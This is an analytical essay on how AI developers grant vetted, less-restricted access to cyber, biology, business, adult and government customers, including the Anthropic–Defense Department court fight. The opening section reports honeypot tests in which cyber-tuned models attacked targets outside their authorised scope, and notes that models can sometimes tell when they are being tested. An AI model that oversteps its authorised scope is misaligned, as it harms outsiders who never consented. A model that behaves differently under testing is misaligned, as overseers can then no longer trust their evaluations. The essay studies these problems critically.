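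With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations. This is encouraging, but the instructions may not have made a difference. The 0.07% rate in the first test implies at least about 1,300 runs, since one violation in fewer runs would round to a higher percentage. If OpenAI ran the second test about 1,300 times, a true rate as high as 0.2% could still have produced no violations. A much larger test would be more informative.

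The improvement also has more than one possible cause, since GPT-6 Cyber had both specific training to stay within its targets and a newer base model, Astra. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Running Astra on the honeypot under the same conditions would help separate the two effects.

The test is also limited because OpenAI wrote it to prevent a repeat of a past incident. A model could learn to avoid that kind of temptation and still fail at an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests, which include a honeypot. After revising the card on September 9, OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It said readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring,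 and evidence that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November for a select group, it also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer. For now, the worse-behaved model is easier to get, and it went out of bounds in about one run in 18. Safety instructions may improve it too, but the reported figures cover their effect only on GPT-6 Cyber.

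Stricter vetting would not stop a model from acting outside the limits set for it. A respected security firm with a legitimate purpose could pass every identity check, and the model could still harm an outsider who had not agreed to anything.

Technical barriers around the model are a better defence here than further checks on the user. OpenAI recommends that customers run security work in an isolated environment, away from important systems and the open internet, and specify which actions the model may take. It also strongly encourages users of Codex, its coding tool, to turn on auto-review, which examines actions that need elevated permissions and can block destructive ones. This is mostly advice, so a hurried team could ignore it. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized Access customers to attest that they control outbound network traffic. Such controls would help contain both a stolen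 account and a misbehaving model. Anthropic doesn't require this of Defense Access customers, although they can also use Mythos.

OpenAI's contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their credentials, but it is less clear who would pay if a model attacked a stranger against its user's instructions. The customer must cover claims that arise from use "in violation of" the terms. OpenAI could argue that any attack without permission breaks the terms, even if the model chose the target. A customer who had set a clear scope, isolated the model and turned on auto-review could reasonably reply that the product was at fault.

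## Vetted tiers for businesses, laboratories and adults

Many customers outside computer security also want fewer restrictions. A company that moderates a social network needs a model that will read threats and abuse, and a bank may be unable to let an outside supplier store client records. Virologists want fuller answers about viruses, and some adults want ChatGPT to write erotica. Providers have designed separate checks for these groups, each testing for different things.

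### Business filters on Azure

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service and adds its own filters. Each filter blocks material, such as violent or hateful passages, that reaches a set severity threshold. Every customer can adjust these thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Customers can apply for approval only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme, and they must also meet further requirements.

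Much like Daybreak Blue, approval changes the filter but not the model, so the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Microsoft's product terms and code of conduct also still apply.

Customers apply for modified abuse monitoring on a separate form. Microsoft's staff normally review some of the content that its automated systems flag, to check the systems' judgement. Microsoft stops this human review for approved customers. Its 2025 documentation warned that abuse detection may then be less accurate, and it now says that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. A customer approved on both forms could have no filter and no human reviewer, leaving only the model's trained refusals, the contract and the automated checks as safeguards.

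The published eligibility rule mostly tests the customer's relationship with Microsoft. Whether a company has an account team presumably depends a good deal on how much it spends. Having one is reasonable evidence that the company is identifiable and has something to lose, but little evidence of why it wants the filters off. The rule can also exclude small firms with a good reason for wanting this. In a January 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, the customer nonplasmic (2025) complained of constant problems with overly strict filters and said Microsoft had refused permission to remove them. The post doesn't give Microsoft's reason, which may have been a good one.

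### Zero data retention

Some businesses are content with the model's answers and object only to the developer keeping a copy. Zero data retention resolves that objection without changing the answers. It still loosens safeguards, because the developer loses records that it could have searched for misuse.

Anthropic approves these arrangements for some business customers. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can know that a classifier flagged a conversation without having the conversation itself.

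In June 2026, Anthropic decided to start keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos models, for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the records are needed because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has about a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 attempts. A filter that judges each request alone would stop nearly all of them without detecting that they came from the same customer, which a system with records can do.

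Anthropic said in an August risk report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, the system it now requires for GPT-6 Cyber under zero data retention. The system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. Customers' data stays on infrastructure they control, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys they hold.

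Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published two weeks later, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS lets a customer store the records in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The controls are optional and do not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in the autumn, but its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers and states that filling in the form does not guarantee access.

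This episode is closer to what critics of private exceptions predicted than anything in the security programmes. Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, then changed the rule for the many customers in regulated industries who found it difficult. But EFS keeps the records and the automated search, so the main concession is over who holds the data and who reads the alerts. Anthropic had worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, which suggests that the work began well before OpenAI's preview. The interim arrangement is a clearer loosening, because until EFS is ready, eligible customers get ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said in June it could not safely offer.

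EFS should work well against stolen credentials, which Anthropic gives as one reason for monitoring. A bank's security team would want to know that someone was using the bank's account to develop an attack, and could investigate faster than Anthropic. But if the bank's managers were behind the misuse, the alert would go to them. EFS therefore depends on admitting only organisations that can be trusted to act on bad news about themselves.

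OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its plans for individuals (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). A lawyer working alone with a Pro subscription therefore can't use them, but may have the same duty of confidentiality as a large firm that can.

### Biology at OpenAI

OpenAI has several routes for life scientists, all for organisations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with an existing service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and its usage policies and monitoring still apply. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changes the filter, the model's instructions or both.

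A second route, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives vetted organisations access to the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. They also need a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission", and may use the access only for activities in the approved application, such as vaccine development or public-health work.

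Comparing the applicant's stated purpose with the institution's mission gives OpenAI something to check besides the applicant's word. If a marketing agency asked for help growing viruses, the mismatch would be obvious. The test is weakest at institutions that study dangerous viruses, where a dishonest employee could do the most harm, because almost any virology project would fit their mission.

OpenAI asks about the institution's own controls. Its terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion.

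GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model, has a similar entry test. OpenAI's *Request access* form for the preview asked for research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and tight control over who could log in, and then a government ID check on the person applying. OpenAI limited the April launch to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In September, the company ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI also has a related scheme, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

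Rosalind's approved users get a different model, which OpenAI promotes mainly for its skill at research. The first version beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research work such as searching the literature and designing protocols. A laboratory that mainly wants fewer refusals might therefore gain more from looser access to a general model. A laboratory that designs DNA for cloning experiments, where Rosalind improved most, would have more reason to want Rosalind.

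Vetting users is only one way to limit the risk. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Withholding such data would not help the virologist, since it would affect approved and unapproved users alike, but it would not depend on accurate vetting.

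### Biology at Anthropic

Anthropic mostly handles biology as it handles security, giving approved customers Mythos instead of Fable. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the model is available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes.

The life-science route is newer than the CVP. In late August, Anthropic said it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, so biologists and chemists outside the programme had to use the weaker Opus models.

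The same August announcement offered free access to scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions, once Anthropic had verified that their laboratory's head was a principal investigator. Anthropic evidently accepted a scientist's position as grounds for free access, but not for looser safeguards.

Events two weeks later supported that caution. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder discusses the five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails to stop such use.

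Such research is often dual-use, so the cases don't establish that any of these scientists wanted to hurt anyone. But they show the limits of checking credentials, because a programme that verified only that applicants were real scientists would have approved all of them.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI has not released the adult mode it promised for ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he defended the plan after a backlash. OpenAI first aimed to release the mode in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported a second delay, which OpenAI attributed to higher-priority upgrades.

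In March, OpenAI put the feature on indefinite hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that staff, investors and advisors had objected. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotic content.

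OpenAI went ahead with age detection, though, and used it to tighten safeguards. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and began enrolling every user it could detect who was under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The changes included stricter limits on explicit sexual content, violence and self-harm (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan objects that OpenAI has shown it can remove harmful features and is choosing to leave them in for adults.

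An age estimate that is accurate enough for the teenage version of ChatGPT could still be too inaccurate for an adult mode. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18, a system that misclassified 10% of each age group would treat 90 adults as teenagers and 10 teenagers as adults. At present, those 10 teenagers would get the ordinary ChatGPT, which restricts erotica. If an adult mode relied on the same estimate, they could get explicit material. OpenAI could instead require an ID check for the adult mode, which would prevent most of these errors, but users would have to link their identity to their interest in erotica.

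The 90 adults have a milder problem, which seems to have occurred in practice at OpenAI. *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, mentions complaints from adults whom the system had taken for minors. They could correct the mistake through Persona, the company that also checks OpenAI's security applicants.

The launch would have faced obstacles even with better age checks, because adults can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's stated wish to study attachment applies to them as much as to teenagers. Other companies have weighed this differently. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with xAI's Grok, which is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails.

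### Purpose, standing and age

| Arrangement | What the check mainly tests | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure without filters or human review | The customer's relationship with Microsoft | Filters or monitoring |
| Zero data retention and EFS | The organisation's eligibility | Who holds the records and reads the alerts |
| OpenAI's biology access | Purpose, and the institution's standing and controls | How much detail the customer gets on dual-use topics |
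| ChatGPT's planned adult mode | Age | Limits on sexual content |

An age check suits erotica because the main reason to exclude someone is that they are a child. It would be nearly useless for biology, where the people a developer worries about are mostly adults who could prove their age.

Requiring institutional backing works better for laboratories, since experiments with dangerous organisms usually need a building, equipment and colleagues who might notice something wrong. But some biology needs only a computer. An independent researcher who analyses genomes at home has no institution to vouch for them, and OpenAI's biology routes do not admit individuals. Security programmes would lose many more good applicants if they required institutional backing, which is partly why both companies let individuals into their lower tiers. The requirement would make no sense for erotica, because customers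 would need their employer's support.

A large company's reputation is also a better reason to trust it with records than with dangerous answers. It probably has compliance staff who can investigate an alert, which is most of what EFS requires of it. But it may also employ tens of thousands of people, and its reputation is very weak evidence of what any one of them would do with detailed help on a virus.

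Developers would most like to know the purpose of a dual-use request, and purpose is the hardest thing to check. OpenAI can compare a biology project with an institution's published mission, and a security tester can show a client's permission. A social network that wants unfiltered violent text can cite its moderation work. Someone who wants erotica has no comparable document, and most people would think it strange if OpenAI asked for a reason.

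## Do government versions satisfy the governments that ask for them?

A military or intelligence agency can easily prove its identity, but its lawful work can include things a developer forbids everyone else to do, such as breaking into foreign computers. A developer that wants such agencies as customers can make the model refuse less or change the contract to permit more uses. Anthropic did both for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department praised the model but rejected the contract, and the two sides have been in court since March 2026.

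### What Claude Gov changes

The department had been using Claude Gov for about three months when Anthropic announced it in June 2025. These models refuse less when handling classified material, and Anthropic offers them only to people who work in classified environments. An ordinary model might refuse to work with documents marked secret, which would make it nearly useless to an analyst who reads them all day.

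The filters differ too, though the announcement didn't mention them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's suit against the department, described the differences in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial Claude has real-time filters that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block a request or affect the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts.

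This is looser than anything in the CVP, where Anthropic usually insists on keeping records in return for relaxing its filters. Here it gave up both the records and the filters, presumably because no intelligence agency would send records of classified work to a private company. The remaining safeguards are the model's training and the contract.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the behaviour changed. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which suggests why an agency might want a special version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin found nothing in the record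 to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the company's fix.

### How the contract loosened

In 2024, Anthropic said its first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and get early warning of military activity. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower-risk category in the company's safety policy.

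By January 2026, the terms for the partners that supplied Claude to the Defense Department also allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic had kept its ban on malicious cyber operations in 2024. The wording could exaggerate the change, because Anthropic may not regard an authorised military operation as malicious and the two sets of terms covered different customers. Even so, these private exceptions grew, as some critics had predicted. In 2024 they allowed Claude to be used to read and analyse intelligence, and by 2026 they let the military use it to help attack a network.

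The department's terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see how the department used the model.

For about two years the department seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 it and the General Services Administration approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Lin noted that the department identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic during that time, although it knew about both bans.

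### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

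On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was too unreliable. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic has some authority on what Claude might collect, but not on gaps in the law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

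A proposal from the start of the talks probably did Anthropic some harm. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but a commander would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Exceptions agreed in advance would have avoided this objection.

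Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

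Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump responded the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

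Hegseth formally designated the company on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. The first law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Lin in California. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a similar definition but uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Challenges under that act go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

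On March 26, Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on April 8, the Washington judges refused to suspend the second designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

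In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures, and its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

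Much of the ruling depended on how Claude works once installed. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. But a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this account. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

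The remaining issue was the department's lack of trust in Anthropic. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence that the department was retaliating. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the penalties it added.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The static model addresses part of this objection, since Anthropic can't switch anything off. But a commander who isn't sure whether a lawful task counts as mass surveillance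 still has to ask someone, and the delay could matter.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law requires no hostile motive. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes both sides. On the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a system can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. The court could therefore look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

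Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the act to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable.

The two courts could disagree about the definition because they were reading different laws. Their rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington rejected that claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

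Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This makes more sense as a concern about training than as the similar-sounding fear the government had dropped in California. Even a static model can refuse an unforeseen request at a bad moment, because its trained refusals remain wherever it is deployed. The department's tests reduce that risk but can't cover every situation.

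Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted him as saying the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it a "fundamental black box". Both descriptions would fit any large AI model, including those from the department's preferred suppliers.

After the two rulings, the position is as follows.

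| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

The department can apparently keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including products that contractors build for it. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and a company that makes aircraft parts for the military may still use Claude for its accounting.

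Neither case is finished. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. In California, the government has appealed against the March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

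### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI also announced three red lines, which forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

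The claim is easier to assess if the wording and the technical controls are considered separately.

| | Anthropic's terms in January 2026 | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Many military uses, with listed bans | All lawful purposes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Red line |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Red line where law or policy requires human control |
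| Filters | None that can block a request | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
| Developer's access after deployment | None | Continues, through a cloud service |

OpenAI seems to have more technical control than Anthropic had. It says it can independently verify that the department respects the red lines, and it won't install its models on devices in the field, where they might end up inside a weapon. Anthropic had no comparable way of checking. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, but he was writing about a rival on the day the government cut off his company.

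OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, at least on weapons. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that the weapons limit applies only where law or policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban did not depend on the law or the department's policy. If the policy changes, how much protection OpenAI's version gives will depend on whether the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing.

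The surveillance limit raises a similar problem. Suppose the law allowed an agency to buy the location records of millions of Americans and have an AI model search them for suspicious patterns. This would presumably breach Anthropic's terms despite being legal. Under OpenAI's terms, the agency could argue that its purpose was lawful, while OpenAI could argue that the search was mass surveillance. Who is right depends on which clause takes priority, and OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

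Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim that its deal prevents domestic mass surveillance "misleading at best". The Decoder also thought the phrase about lawful purposes left a lot of room. These criticisms are persuasive about the published wording but less so about the filters, which could block a lawful request if OpenAI set them that way. The department might not accept that, since Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" a required term in its contracts for AI services.

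### Did the special version fail?

One reading of the dispute is that no special version could have worked, because the department objected to a supplier setting any limits. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, but the deal still failed. Michael's memo dated the problem to Anthropic's insistence on terms that went beyond the law. On this view, each concession narrowed the dispute but left open who sets the limits, which was the department's main concern.

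The opposite reading is that Claude Gov worked well and the arrangement broke down over two uses out of many. Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, the company had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. He had an interest in saying so, but the government didn't dispute it, and Hegseth's own praise supports it. The department also wanted to keep Claude for up to six more months, which suggests that the product wasn't failing.

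There is little evidence that the two bans interfered with actual work. Lin's ruling describes no military task that Claude Gov refused or that Anthropic stopped. The closest case was when an Anthropic executive, speaking to another of the department's software suppliers, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and the company did nothing to stop the use. The weapons ban in particular may not have restricted the military so far. Fox News reported that the US military had used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict but said that humans made the final decisions.

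The second reading is right about the model. The department wanted different terms and wasn't complaining about Claude Gov's refusals, so retraining could not have settled the dispute. It had accepted the old terms for two years before its policy changed. A developer can build exactly the version an agency asks for and still lose the customer when new officials ask for something else.

The first reading is stronger on the contract, but it has trouble explaining OpenAI's deal. If the department would not accept any limits from a supplier, it should have rejected OpenAI's red lines too. Michael's March 4 email also suggests he thought some wording could satisfy both sides. One possible answer is that OpenAI's red lines forbid only what the law already forbids, so the department conceded nothing. The location-records example would help decide between the two explanations. If OpenAI could refuse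 that work without breaching its contract, the department will accept some supplier limits, and its quarrel with Anthropic was about wording, the phone call or personal hostility. If not, the department was objecting to any limits set by a supplier.

Lin's ruling supports a third explanation, that the limits mattered less to the government than the publicity. She thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once it had punished the company in public. This would explain why Michael was negotiating so warmly the day after the designation, but not why the department had demanded permission for all lawful uses months before newspapers reported the dispute.

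### What holding out costs

Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two uses, but a limit that each company sets for itself restrains the government only if every capable supplier keeps to it. If four such suppliers each had an independent 90% chance of refusing a particular use under pressure, all four would refuse about 66% of the time. At 70% each, that falls to 24%. In practice, companies watch one another, so their choices aren't independent. Once one agrees, a supplier that still refuses loses the business without preventing the use, so it becomes easier for the next one to give in.

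A supplier that declines a contract normally loses only that contract, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

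The injunction prevented much of this damage. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because the penalties were already on hold by then. The company also gained some customers. The Decoder reported that users turned to Claude in support of Anthropic after the OpenAI deal, making it the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. A company that sold mainly to the military would not have had consumer sales to offset its losses.

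Rivals took the business but gave Anthropic some support. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk and asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. This support did not make the department accept the two bans, but it may have made Anthropic harder to portray as a saboteur.

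Anthropic's best protection was probably having a model that the government wanted. In April, with both lawsuits under way, its executives and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model, according to news reports. Agencies evidently didn't fear Anthropic enough to go without its strongest model. A developer with average models would have much less bargaining power.

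The September ruling makes it riskier for any company to refuse the department's terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Before the ruling, a company could assume that the worst result of a failed negotiation was losing the sale. Now it also has to consider whether the department will treat its terms as a threat to the supply chain, and whether other customers will leave as a result.

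A developer might try to avoid this by accepting the department's wording, as OpenAI did, and relying on its own filters. That would give it more practical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. But if "deny" means declining to allow something, whatever the motive, a filter that blocks a lawful military request seems to fit the majority's definition at least as well as a contract term that Anthropic could not enforce. Katsas's worry about models shutting down unexpectedly also applies more directly to a cloud service whose supplier can update the filters at any time. OpenAI's arrangement therefore depends on the department continuing to find the company's filters reasonable.

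## What can the public and regulators see?

Much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov, including that it has no filter that can block a request, came out in a lawsuit. If the Defense Department had quietly renewed its arrangement, the public would probably still not know these details.

Critics who say special tiers escape scrutiny are right about that product. The security programmes are better documented, but the developers mostly publish their rules and say little about how the rules work in practice.

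### What the developers publish

The table covers what the two companies appear to have made public by early December 2026.

| | Anthropic's CVP | OpenAI's Daybreak | Biology programmes | Government versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Listed for each tier, with bans | Described for each tier | Described broadly | Partly, through announcements, contract extracts and court papers |
| Refusal rates | None found by tier | One internal test of three models | None found by tier | None found |
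| Numbers admitted, rejected and removed | None found | Occasional counts of partners | None found | None found |
| Misuse by approved users | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Contract exceptions | Individual approvals are private | Standard terms are public, individual consents private | Standard terms are public | A general notice (Anthropic), extracts (OpenAI) |
| Safety tests of the version supplied | Published for Mythos, but not for each filter setting | System card for GPT-6 Cyber | Addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 | No system card found for Claude Gov |

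The few published counts concern small early releases. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reported that about 30 partners had the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Readers can infer little from that number about Daybreak as a whole, which OpenAI wanted to open to thousands of people.

The public can learn more from participants' names than from a count. In April, OpenAI listed 17 companies that had signed up to support its programme. Eight were financial firms and nine sold technology or security, so the list included no hospitals, utilities or public agencies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defenders with fewer resources, and named four security companies among the first recipients. The list of 17 included only companies willing to be named, so it may not represent the membership, but people who worry about small defenders can still check who is on it.

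Figures on misuse would be the hardest to interpret, because a developer could truthfully report that it had found no misuse even when some had occurred. In the invented screening example, five misusers got past the checks. If monitoring had a 20% chance of catching each one, there would be about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of missing all five.

### System cards for three special versions

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it promised a system card "at a later date". The launch post contained a risk rating and several test results, including two on which the new model did worse than the general one. By early December, the recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included a card for GPT-6 Cyber but not one for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Those updates seem to go back only to October, so OpenAI may have published the card before then, or it may not have published it yet.

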